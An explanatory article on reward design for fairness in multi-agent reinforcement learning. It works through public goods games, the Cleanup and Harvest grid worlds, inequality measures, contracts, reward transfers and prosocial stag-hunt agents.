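# Fairness in the reward design of multi-agent systems: own reward against consideration for the group

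## How an agent's reward can set it against its group

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number as a reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn at once in a shared environment, so each program's actions affect what the others can get. The designer chooses whose results count towards each program's reward. Rewarding a program only for its own results may teach it to profit at the others' expense, but including the others' results may leave it with less than a neighbour that is rewarded only for its own. Fairness in reward design concerns how to write the rewards with both risks in mind.

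The problem can arise wherever learning programs share a resource. Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of video players that share a network connection and learn which picture quality to request, where one player's demand can spoil another's stream. The survey also distinguishes societal fairness, which concerns the unfavourable treatment of people for their race, gender or age, from fairness in allocation, which concerns how a system divides resources among its users. The second meaning is the relevant one here.

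### Agents, payoffs and equilibria

An agent is a program that chooses actions and learns from the reward they bring. Its payoff is what it gets from the environment (apples, tokens, bandwidth) before the designer adds or subtracts anything. Its designed reward is the number that training maximises. In the simplest case, the designed reward is just the agent's own payoff, and the agent is called selfish, a term that describes its reward and not its motives. A considerate agent has a designed reward or constraints that take account of what happens to others. Payoff and designed reward need separate names because a considerate agent can earn a high designed reward and a low payoff.

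Agents act over many steps, so a single reward matters less than the return, which is the agent's reward added up over time with later rewards usually counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, an apple 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. An agent trained to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards therefore gives little weight to harm that comes late, even harm to itself.

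The usual model of several agents in one world is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. At each step, every agent picks an action, and the game's current state and the agents' actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own reward. A policy, or strategy, is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In many of these games, an agent observes only the part of the world around it.

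A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, write the condition as an inequality that has to hold in every state and for every agent i:

Vᵢ(all agents play their equilibrium policies) ≥ Vᵢ(agent i switches to any other policy, the rest stay put)

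Here Vᵢ is agent i's expected return. A game may have several such equilibria. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome gives some agent more without giving another agent less. A Nash equilibrium need not be Pareto optimal, so selfish agents can settle on one outcome even when another would give some of them more and none of them less.

### A public goods game with four agents

Four agents hold 10 tokens each. Each agent decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. A kept token is worth 1 to its owner, while a contributed token pays 0.4 to each of the four agents, the contributor included. If agent i contributes cᵢ tokens, then

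payoffᵢ = 10 − cᵢ + 0.4 × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄)

An agent that contributes one more token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, so it gains 0.6 by keeping the token, whatever the others do. But the group of four receives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 from a contributed token and only 1 from a kept one. Keeping the token therefore leaves the other three agents with 1.2 less in total.

| Agents that give all 10 tokens | Payoff of each giver | Payoff of each keeper | Sum of payoffs |
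|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| 4 | 16 | – | 64 |

An agent that switches from keeping all its tokens to giving them all always loses 6. Its payoff falls from 10 to 4 if nobody else gives, and from 22 to 16 if everybody else gives everything. Keeping everything is therefore each agent's best choice whatever the others do, and the only Nash equilibrium is the one in which all four keep their tokens and get 10 each. This equilibrium is not Pareto efficient, because they would get 16 each if they all gave everything. But that outcome is not an equilibrium, because any one agent could raise its payoff from 16 to 22 by keeping its tokens, which would reduce the other three agents' payoffs to 12 each.

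When only a few agents cooperate, they can end up worse off than if nobody had. If two agents give and two keep, the givers get 8 each instead of 10. The givers end up with more than 10 only if a third agent also gives, and even then the remaining keeper gets far more than they do.

The outcome with a lone keeper, who gets 22 while the other three agents get 12 each, is also Pareto optimal. No agent can get more than 22 in this game, and only a lone keeper can get that much, so any change that helped the others would hurt the keeper. Pareto optimality rules out the wasteful outcome where everyone keeps, but it gives no reason to prefer 16 for everyone to 22 for one agent and 12 for the rest. A designer who prefers 16 for everyone needs another standard.

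### Cleanup and Harvest

The public goods game has one move and no map, but much of the evidence about learning agents comes from two grid worlds, Cleanup and Harvest, where agents move around and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) put groups of five agents in both worlds to test agents that lose reward when payoffs are unequal.

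Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which an individual gives up reward to provide something that everyone shares. Apples grow in a field that gets its water from a river elsewhere on the map. As waste builds up in the river, apples appear more slowly, and eventually they stop appearing. Each episode starts with slightly more waste than it takes to stop them, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the river before anybody can eat. Cleaning earns no reward, and once a few agents are doing it, any single agent does best by collecting apples instead.

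In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. According to the supplement by Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot regrows an apple with probability 0.005 per step if there is one apple within two squares, 0.02 if there are two, and 0.05 if there are three or more, which works out to average waits of 200, 50 and 20 steps. With no apple that close, the probability is zero, so a patch that agents have stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. When an agent takes the second-to-last apple in a patch, the group therefore loses far more than that one apple, but the agent collects its full reward at once. This makes Harvest a commons dilemma, in which agents cooperate by holding back. In both worlds, agents can also fine one another with a beam, and each hit subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's.

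Harvest closely follows a game introduced a year earlier in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). A single agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, because all the losses from overharvesting fell on it. Groups of selfish learners moved at random at first, and the apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes they harvested so quickly that they emptied the map around the middle of each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. Holding back would not have helped any one agent, because it would have given up apples and still suffered from the others' harvesting. Total harvests recovered later in training through conflict, as agents learned to use the beam on each other. In this version the beam removed its target from the game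 for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at any one time.

Newer learning methods than those of 2017 have not removed the dilemma. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt both worlds in faster software and trained agents with a current standard algorithm. In Clean Up, selfish agents scored 0, while agents that all received the group's total as their reward scored about 970. In the open version of Harvest, selfish agents scored 67 and group-rewarded agents 420. The selfish agents did poorly because they had learned to pursue their own reward, not because they lacked skill at picking apples.

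### When a game is a sequential social dilemma

In the everyday sense, a social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) starts from a slightly wider formal definition, based on a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. A player receives R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator, and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed or fear. Greed means T > R, so a player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with it. Fear means P > S, so a player does better by defecting against a defector than by cooperating with it. Chicken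 has only greed, Stag Hunt has only fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

In a game like Harvest, no single action counts as cooperating, because picking an apple can be harmless or ruinous depending on what is around it. Leibo and colleagues therefore labeled whole policies. They sorted some into a cooperative set and others into a defecting set, had them play each other, and checked whether the average returns satisfied the inequalities. Since cooperativeness comes in degrees, the sorting needs a threshold on some measure, such as how often an agent fires its beam.

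Hughes and colleagues extended the definition to any number of agents. Write C(k) for the average payoff of an agent that cooperates when k of the others cooperate, and D(k) for the payoff of one that defects. A plot of both curves against k is a Schelling diagram. With N agents, the game is a sequential social dilemma if

- C(N−1) > D(0): universal cooperation beats universal defection;
- C(N−1) > C(0): universal cooperation beats cooperating alone among defectors;
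- fear holds, with D(k) > C(k) when k is small, or greed holds, with D(k) > C(k) when k is large, or both.

The public goods game has only one move, but it meets the same conditions. If cooperating means giving everything, C(k) = 4 + 4k and D(k) = 10 + 4k. C(3) = 16 then exceeds both D(0) = 10 and C(0) = 4, and defection leads by 6 at every k, so both fear and greed are present. Guo and colleagues plotted the curves for their versions of Cleanup and Harvest, which differ from the public goods game and from each other. Clean Up showed greed, because apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough do, an agent does better by staying in the field. Open Harvest showed fear. An agent among cooperators did better by cooperating, but a single defector severely cut the others' returns, because defectors take the last apple of a patch. Because of this difference, a remedy that works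 in one of these two games may well fail in the other.

A weakness of the definition is that the curves could change with the policies chosen to represent cooperation and defection. Guo and colleagues took their cooperators from agents trained on the group's total reward and their defectors from selfish agents. Hughes and colleagues instead altered the environments, for instance by removing some agents' ability to clean. Agents can also behave differently in two games with the same payoff structure. Leibo and colleagues found that both of their test games, one about gathering apples and one about hunting in a pack, reduced to a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet a change that encouraged cooperation in one discouraged it in the other. The inequalities show that a conflict of interest exists, but not how hard it is for a learner to overcome.

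### Measuring how evenly payoffs fall

Efficiency is the sum of all agents' payoffs. It doesn't depend on how the payoffs are divided, so studies of fairness also report at least one measure of the distribution. Three such measures recur in these studies.

The lowest payoff is the simplest measure, since it considers only the worst-off agent. The Gini index compares every agent with every other. It is the sum of the absolute differences in payoff over all ordered pairs of agents, divided by 2N times the sum of payoffs, where N is the number of agents. Zero means perfect equality. Perolat et al. and Hughes et al. report one minus this index as "equality", so higher values are fairer. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the payoffs divided by their mean, and it is also zero when all payoffs are equal.

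The lone keeper receives 22 and the other three agents receive 12 each. The keeper's payoff differs from each of the others by 10, so the differences sum to 60 when each pair is counted twice. The payoffs sum to 58, so the Gini index is 60 / (2 × 4 × 58) = 0.13 and equality is 1 − 0.13 = 0.87. The mean is 14.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so the coefficient of variation is 0.30.

| Outcome | Efficiency | Lowest payoff | Gini index | Coefficient of variation |
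|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keep | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| One keeps, three give | 58 | 12 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| All give | 64 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

By both the Gini index and the coefficient of variation, general keeping is perfectly fair, and fairer than the outcome with one keeper, even though it leaves every agent worse off. Ranking the three outcomes by their lowest payoff gives a more sensible order. That measure also has a flaw, since it would not change if the keeper's payoff fell from 22 to 12 and nobody else gained.

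In trained systems, too, equality can be high even when the group's total reward has fallen. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which still uses Cleanup and Harvest as its test worlds, compares several designed rewards in Harvest. Under two of them, the group's total reward rose fast, then fell and settled well below its peak, yet equality was high under every method. A high equality score in Harvest is therefore weak evidence that a reward design works. A good total does not guarantee an even split either. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained teams of pursuers to catch an evader and found that they needed a shared reward to coordinate well. The shared reward alone did not make them fair, because the strategies they learned steered the captures towards one pursuer.

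The Gini formula also assumes that payoffs are not negative. Fines of 50 can push an agent's total below zero, and the index then loses its usual meaning.

The price of fairness connects the two concerns by measuring the share of the greatest possible efficiency that is lost by choosing a fair outcome. In the public goods game it is zero, because the equal split at 16 each also has the largest sum. The only agent that does worse under the equal split is one that would otherwise have kept its tokens while the rest gave.

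### Why ordinary reward shaping cannot do the job

Designers have long added extra terms to rewards, mostly to speed up learning. A soccer-playing agent that earns reward only for goals learns slowly, and a small bonus for progress can help. The danger is that the agent learns to collect the bonus and neglects the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that is safe in this respect. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and pays on each move from s to s′ the extra reward

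F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode these extra rewards cancel, because the potential added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it. If the potential is zero at the end, their discounted sum is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot influence that sum, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Wiewiora (2003) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a common family of learning methods, such shaping is equivalent to giving the learner different initial estimates.

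Lu and colleagues extended the result to games. If every agent's extra reward has this form, the shaped game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original. They also proved that an extra reward of any other form may change the equilibria of some game. *ARMS* (2026) adds that, in games without chance, the equilibria also stay the same if, whatever the other agents do, each agent's new reward ranks the possible courses of play in the same order as the old one.

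This guarantee helps a designer who wants to speed up learning, but not one who wants fairness, because the only equilibrium of the public goods game is for every agent to keep its tokens, and a fairness term is meant to remove that equilibrium. Suppose the designer gives the start of the game a potential of −5. Shaping then adds 5 to every outcome, so the lone keeper gets 27 instead of the 21 it would have got by giving, and keeping still wins by 6. The same is true if the potential measures equality, since an agent would gain a bonus as the payoffs evened out and lose it before the episode ended. To make giving the better choice, the designer has to add more than 0.6 to the contributor's reward for each token it contributes, and any term that does so reverses the agent's ranking of its options.

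*SAT-MARL* (2020) points out that potential-based shaping can raise or lower the performance that agents reach in practice, even though it doesn't change the equilibria. In Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, a well-chosen potential might therefore steer learners towards cooperation. It cannot do this in games where greed rules out a cooperative equilibrium.

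### Five views on writing the reward

A fairness term therefore has to change the agents' incentives, so the safety guarantee no longer holds. There are five main views on what a designer should do. The first is to add no fairness term, reward each agent only for its own results, and seek cooperation through the rules of the environment or the agents' interactions. The second is reward sharing, which mixes each agent's own payoff with the payoffs of others so that it gains when they gain. The third is inequity aversion, which subtracts a penalty when an agent's payoff differs from those of others. The fourth is to choose a welfare function that combines all agents' returns into one score and train the agents to raise it. The fifth is to let each agent pursue its own payoff within limits on what it may do to others.

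## The case for rewarding each agent only for its own results

Agents in the public goods game keep their tokens because, under the rules, each gets more by keeping them than by contributing them. A designer can change the rules while keeping each agent's designed reward equal to its payoff. The new rules might add further rounds, a record of past behaviour, or a way for agents to pay each other. Such payments are compatible with this view because they are part of what an agent actually gets, and the designer adds no term for fairness. If the new rules work, an agent cooperates because cooperating leaves it with more.

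### Reasons to leave the reward alone

One argument is that individual rewards make it easier to assign credit, that is, to work out which actions brought a reward. Suppose the four agents contribute at random and independently of each other. Each token an agent contributes lowers its own payoff by 0.6, and each token from another agent raises it by 0.4. The agent's own choices then account for 43% of the variance in its payoff, but only 25% of the variance in the group's total, which every agent's token raises by the same 0.6. An agent rewarded for the total therefore learns from a noisier signal, which can leave some agents idle.

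Considerate rewards also require information, because an agent cannot learn from a neighbour's payoff unless somebody measures it and passes it on. In *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, Dong, Li and colleagues object that many fairness methods require agents to share private information or force them into a common scheme, which exposes them to exploitation. In their 2025 experiments on three tasks with scarce resources, selfish learners had among the highest total returns, and the same kind of learner did worse when trained on the average reward. The selfish learners did about as well as the voluntary scheme that Dong and colleagues propose, in which a shared policy influences the agents that join. However, high total returns do not show that the agents shared them evenly.

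Owners may also abandon prosocial agents under competition. The owner of an agent that gives everything in the public goods game could gain 6 a round by replacing it with one that keeps everything. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) argues that independent, self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt a reward term that goes beyond their own payoffs. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training or prompting a language model to be prosocial helps only if its provider or user chooses to do it. It also cites findings that models trained to reason cooperate less, and concludes that prosocial training may not withstand real incentives and growing capabilities.

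### Repetition, reputation and mediators

If the same four agents play again and again, they can make cooperation conditional. Suppose each agent gives all its tokens until somebody keeps some, and from then on keeps everything for ever. An agent that always gives earns 16 a round, while a defector earns 22 once and 10 in every later round. With discount factor γ, cooperation holds if

16 / (1 − γ) ≥ 22 + 10γ / (1 − γ)

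Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ gives 16 ≥ 22 − 12γ, so γ must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both sides of the original inequality equal 32.

The others also have to notice the defection. If a defector can collect 22 for d rounds before they retaliate, the condition becomes γᵈ ≥ 0.5. With γ at 0.9, this holds for a delay of six rounds but not seven. The agents also must not know which round is the last. As Willis and colleagues explain, nobody has a reason to cooperate in a known final round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

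Reputation extends the same logic to agents that keep changing partners. If an agent defects, its next partner can see its record and refuse to cooperate. The record has to be fairly detailed for this to work, because an agent that kept its tokens to punish a defector looks like a defector itself unless the record also shows whom it was playing against.

A mediator, a third party that agents may let decide for them and whose rule they know in advance, can work in a single round. Suppose the mediator contributes all the agents' tokens if all four delegate, and otherwise keeps each delegating agent's tokens for that agent. If all four delegate, they get 16 each. An agent that refuses gets at most 10, because the mediator then keeps the other agents' tokens for them. If another agent refuses, an agent loses nothing by delegating, since the mediator keeps its tokens for it, as it would have done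 itself.

### Subsidies and contracts

A subsidy makes giving the better choice if it exceeds the 0.6 per token that an agent would gain by keeping. At a subsidy of 0.7 per token, an agent among three givers gets 16 + 7 = 23 by giving and 22 by keeping. Funding this from outside would be wasteful, because subsidising 40 tokens would cost 28 and the group gains only 24 when everyone gives. But the other three agents can split each contributor's subsidy equally. When all four give, each pays 7 and receives 7, so all of them end with 16. A lone keeper pays 7 and receives no subsidy, which reduces its payoff from 22 to 15.

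Selfish agents would agree to such a scheme in advance, since without it they expect 10 each. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) turned this idea into a general method. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract, a rule that moves reward between agents depending on what happens. Any other agent can veto it. If none does, the contract binds them all for the whole game, though each can still choose any action and accept the transfer the contract sets for it.

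Christoffersen and colleagues proved that, in any Markov game whose state all agents can see, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total reward if the agents have a wide enough choice of contracts. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every state the game can reach, so the equilibrium cannot depend on threats that an agent would not carry out.

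Learning such contracts was harder than proving that they work. In the 2022 experiments, groups of two, four and eight agents trained with a standard algorithm did well in one-move games but fell short in larger versions of Cleanup. They had to learn which contracts to propose while still learning how to behave under each one. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. Agents first learned to play under randomly drawn contracts, then kept those policies fixed while they learned to propose and accept contracts. In Cleanup and Harvest, this usually brought at least as much total reward as a single controller trained to run every agent. But the researchers wrote the form of each contract by hand. The Cleanup contract paid agents for each piece of waste they removed, and the Harvest contract fined them for picking apples where few other apples grew. A designer who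 doesn't know which actions cause the harm couldn't write such terms.

### Agents that learn what to pay

Agents could also work out for themselves which behaviour to pay for. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, gave each agent a second learned function, separate from its policy, that looks at what the others do and decides how much reward to send them. Training repeats four steps:

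1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its payoff plus whatever the others send.
2. Each agent updates its policy using that combined reward.
3. The agents play again with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payments to raise its own payoff in the new episode, minus a cost for what it paid in the old one.

The second episode is needed because receiving reward from another agent changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises reward within a single episode, so it would miss this effect. Yang and colleagues showed the difference in a game called Escape Room, where one agent must lose 1 point by pulling a lever so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Agents trained with their method came close to the best possible total of 9. Ordinary learners that could send reward as an extra action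 succeeded only in some runs. In a small version of Cleanup, one agent cleaned full time, while the other collected almost all the apples and gave the cleaner some of its reward. The pair collected more apples than agents trained with inequity aversion.

Yang and colleagues counted the cost of these payments when training the payment function but did not subtract it from the reward that trained the payer's own actions, so the payments were not true transfers. A system that had to fund payments from real payoffs might behave differently. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents using the method learned to cooperate with each other, but when one of them faced an ordinary learner, it paid its partner to cooperate and kept defecting. Recipients could not refuse a payment, and Yang and colleagues left open how to stop an agent from using payments to exploit others.

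### The smallest transfer that works

If payments are costly, agents will want to promise as little as possible. Willis and colleagues asked in 2023 how much of its own payoff an agent can keep while cooperation still pays whatever the others do. In the simplest arrangement, every agent keeps a share s of its payoff and divides the rest equally among the others:

payoff after transfersᵢ = s × payoffᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' payoffs)

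The largest share that resolves the dilemma is the game's self-interest level. In the public goods game, giving a token costs the giver 0.6 and brings the other three agents 1.2 in total. After transfers, the giver's result changes by

−0.6s + (1 − s)/3 × 1.2 = 0.4 − s

Giving therefore increases an agent's reward if each agent keeps less than 40% of its own payoff. This limit is higher than the 25% each would keep if all four split everything equally. The limit falls in larger groups if the pot's total return stays the same. With ten agents sharing 1.6 per token, each would have to keep less than 16%.

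The formula has the same form as reward sharing, but here the agents agree to transfer the actual payoffs, whereas in reward sharing the designer changes only the reward used to train each agent.

Agents can keep more of their own rewards when they share only with those who affect them. Willis and colleagues compared two versions of a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma. When each player's cooperation benefited both others, players could keep at most 60% of their payoffs. When it benefited only one particular neighbour, players could keep 75% by promising the other 25% to the player whose cooperation benefited them.

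Worlds such as Harvest have no payoff tables, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level by training agents. They started with seven selfish agents and gradually raised the share of its rewards that each passed on. In Commons Harvest, the group's total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%, so the level lies between those shares. In Clean Up, it lies between 25% and 29%. These estimates come from five training runs. Agents that had first learned alone, rather than in a selfish group, also learned to cooperate while keeping somewhat more of their rewards.

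In both worlds, agents that kept their share at the estimated level achieved the best totals in a separate check. They did better than agents that all received an equal share of the total, which supports the argument about credit. A third environment, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma under the paper's definition. Selfish agents could do well by eating mushrooms that also benefited the others, because those mushrooms then grew back in greater numbers. Agents trained directly in the full group missed this delayed benefit, but agents trained in groups that grew one member at a time found it. Performance fell slightly when agents exchanged rewards. Selfish agents can therefore do poorly even when their rewards don't conflict, and a better training schedule may be enough to fix this.

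### Language models under changed rules

*CoopEval* (Tewolde et al., 2026) compares several of these mechanisms in the same four games. It used language models as the agents because they could follow written rules without separate training for each game. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma; a three-player public goods game; the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other; and a Trust Game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the proceeds. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was instructed to maximise its own points.

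For repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and players saw results from the last three rounds. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed one, then the players voted and played under the winning proposal. Tewolde and colleagues tested every combination of models three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. They also simulated competition, starting with all six models equally common and letting those with higher payoffs spread over 1,000 steps. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

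| Rules | Average payoff, models equally common | Average payoff after competition |
|---|---|---|
| Single game, no mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' wider history | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, five of the six models almost always defected. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time outside the public goods game, but competition eliminated that cooperation. When repetition, mediators or contracts made cooperating rewarding, competition instead brought cooperation close to its maximum, which is good evidence for changing the rules. The ranking of the mechanisms is less certain, because the margin of error for repetition was 0.14, more than the gap between repetition and mediators.

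Reputation did poorly even though it can support full cooperation in theory. Many models defected in the first round, before anyone had a record, and extra information about partners' past opponents made the results worse. Contracts worked well partly because a whole group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, and sometimes better. In the Trust Game, only 50 to 67% of most models' proposals did so.

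The experiment barely tests the doubt about prosocial training. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to pursue its own points, so the results do not show how a model trained or instructed to consider others would have behaved. A learner rewarded only for its own payoff would also have reason to look for loopholes in a contract, but the simulated competition chose among six existing models and did not train new ones to do this.

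### Who enforces the rules, and who gets the gains

Somebody has to build and run all of these mechanisms. A contract fails if a defector can refuse to pay, and Christoffersen and colleagues rule this out in their model by changing the agents' rewards automatically. For enforcement outside a simulation, Willis and colleagues suggest courts, smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement when its conditions are met), or agents that inspect each other's code before they act. They also assume a currency that all agents value equally. Even then, agents may decline to sign. In Chicken, a player that expects its opponent to cooperate can get 4 by defecting but only 3 under the agreement.

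With contracts, an agent no longer needs to see its neighbours' payoffs, but the enforcer still needs to know who did what. Supporters can reply that this is often easier to find out. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the enforcer need not watch every action if each defection leaves a distinct trace in the state of the world. Considerate rewards also need enforcement when agents have different owners, because somebody has to stop those owners from switching to selfish agents. This reply is much weaker when one designer trains every agent and so controls all the rewards. No owner can then defect, and the argument from good will no longer applies.

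Even perfectly enforced rules may divide the gains unequally. In the repeated public goods game, suppose three agents give and one keeps in every round, and if any giver stops, all four keep forever. A giver gets 12 a round. If it defected, it would get 18 once and 10 a round afterwards, so it continues to give if γ is at least 0.75. Patient agents can therefore settle on this unequal outcome, on everyone giving and getting 16 each, or on everyone keeping. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms they tested.

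Under the contract theorem, contracts remove the wasteful equilibria, but they can make the outcome less fair. The agent that proposes the contract can demand a payment for signing that leaves the others no better off than if they had refused. In the public goods game, the three others would get 10 each without a contract, so the proposer can claim 64 − 30 = 34. The group reaches the highest possible total, but with a Gini index of 0.28, compared with 0.13 for the lone keeper. Letting several agents make proposals does not solve the problem, since the equilibria may then fall short of the best total, as Christoffersen and colleagues found.

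One suggestion is that a designer limit the size of transfers, possibly reducing the total reward. Willis and colleagues propose an extra participant, called the lawyer, to collect any transfers beyond those needed for cooperation and return them to the agents that cooperated. In their example, one player's payoffs are three times the other's. The necessary transfers leave the players with 6 and 2 and the lawyer with 4. If the players had agreed on a ratio of two to one, the lawyer would give 2 to each, and they would end with 8 and 4. Agents still have an incentive to cooperate because defectors receive nothing from the lawyer. But the designer or the agents must choose the ratio, so they need a standard of fairness even when no agent's reward contains one.

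## The case for giving each agent a share of the group's reward

A designer who trains every agent has no need for contracts or courts, because the group's results can go straight into each agent's reward. Reward sharing does this with a single weight w between 0 and 1:

designed rewardᵢ = (1 − w) × payoffᵢ + w × (the group's mean payoff)

At w = 0 the agent is selfish. At w = 1 all agents receive the same reward, so their rewards no longer conflict, though the underlying payoffs are not redistributed.

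Agents in a social dilemma act against their group's interest because part of the harm from each action falls on the others. Sharing rewards makes some of that harm reduce the agent's own reward. To set up sharing, the designer needs to know only the payoffs, whereas the writers of the Cleanup and Harvest contracts had to know which actions did the harm. At w = 1, each agent's reward depends only on the group's total, so the strategies that maximize the total always form a Nash equilibrium, though worse equilibria may also exist.

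### How much sharing makes giving pay

In the public goods game, an agent that gives one more token lowers its own payoff by 0.6 and raises the group's total by 0.6, which raises the mean by 0.15. Its designed reward therefore changes by

−0.6 × (1 − w) + 0.15 × w = 0.75w − 0.6

Giving and keeping earn an agent the same designed reward at w = 0.8. Above that weight, giving earns more whatever the others do, and below it, keeping does. An agent that keeps its tokens while all the others give has a payoff of 22, and the group's mean is 14.5. At w = 0.9 its designed reward is 15.25, less than the 16 it would get by giving. At w = 0.5 its designed reward is 18.25, so it keeps its tokens. Raising w changes an agent's best choice in this game only when w crosses 0.8, so an agent with w = 0.7 has the same best choice as a selfish one.

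The threshold matches the limit that Willis and colleagues' formula gave for voluntary transfers. At w = 0.8, an agent's own payoff counts for 0.2 directly and another 0.2 through the mean, for the same total of 40%.

With n agents, and a return of m to each of them from every contributed token, giving pays if

w > n(1 − m) / (n − 1)

| Agents | Return per token to each agent | Return per token to the group | Giving pays if w is above |
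|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.93 |

A higher return per token lowers the threshold. The effect of group size depends on whether the return to each agent or the return to the whole group stays fixed. If each agent still gets 0.4 from a token, a larger group benefits more from every contribution, and the threshold falls towards 0.6. If the group as a whole still gets 1.6, each agent in a larger group gets a smaller share, and the threshold rises towards 1.

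The grid worlds seem to need about as much sharing. For groups of seven, the self-interest levels that Willis and colleagues estimated in 2025 correspond to a w of 0.78 to 0.83 in Commons Harvest and 0.83 to 0.88 in Clean Up.

### Prosocial agents in stag hunts

Sharing can work at lower weights, and even when only one agent does it, in games where fear is the only reason to defect. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied pairs of agents that each choose whether to hunt a stag or forage. In the basic example, agents that hunt together get 2 each, an agent that forages gets 1 whatever its partner does, and an agent that hunts alone gets g, which is less than 1. A prosocial agent's reward was (1 − α) times its own payoff plus α times its partner's. With two agents, α = 0.5 is equivalent to w = 1.

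An agent gains by hunting if its partner is likely enough to hunt too. The smallest sufficient probability is

p* = (1 − α)(1 − g) / (2 − g)

If g is −2, a selfish agent should hunt only if its partner hunts at least 75% of the time. For a prosocial agent with α = 0.5, the threshold is only 37.5%. If both agents start by hunting half the time, two selfish agents will learn to forage, and each will give the other more reason to keep foraging. A prosocial agent will learn to hunt instead, and once it hunts more than 75% of the time, its selfish partner also does better by hunting.

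Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that if either agent's α is high enough, such learners settle only on joint hunting. In simulations comparing α = 0 with α = 0.5, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. The prosocial agent itself receives 2 from joint hunting instead of 1, so even an owner who cares only about its own agent's payoff may want to make that agent prosocial.

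The advantage of a single prosocial agent shrank in larger groups. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial greatly raised the chance that all would hunt, but one prosocial agent had little influence when every agent played with every other. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a game in which five agents each choose how much effort to make. Effort reduces an agent's own reward, while the benefit they all receive depends on the lowest effort in the group. Coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial. If the others make no effort, an agent that works hard lowers its own reward and helps nobody, so sharing rewards gives it no reason to start.

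How much one prosocial agent helps also depends on how easily agents discover cooperation by chance. In one grid game, a young plant gave 1 point to the agent that picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 points to both agents. One prosocial agent was enough, because it waited for plants to mature, and its partner then often came across mature plants and learned to wait too. In another game, a stag moved towards the nearest agent and often reached it before its partner was close. One prosocial agent brought little benefit there, because it too learned to avoid the stag.

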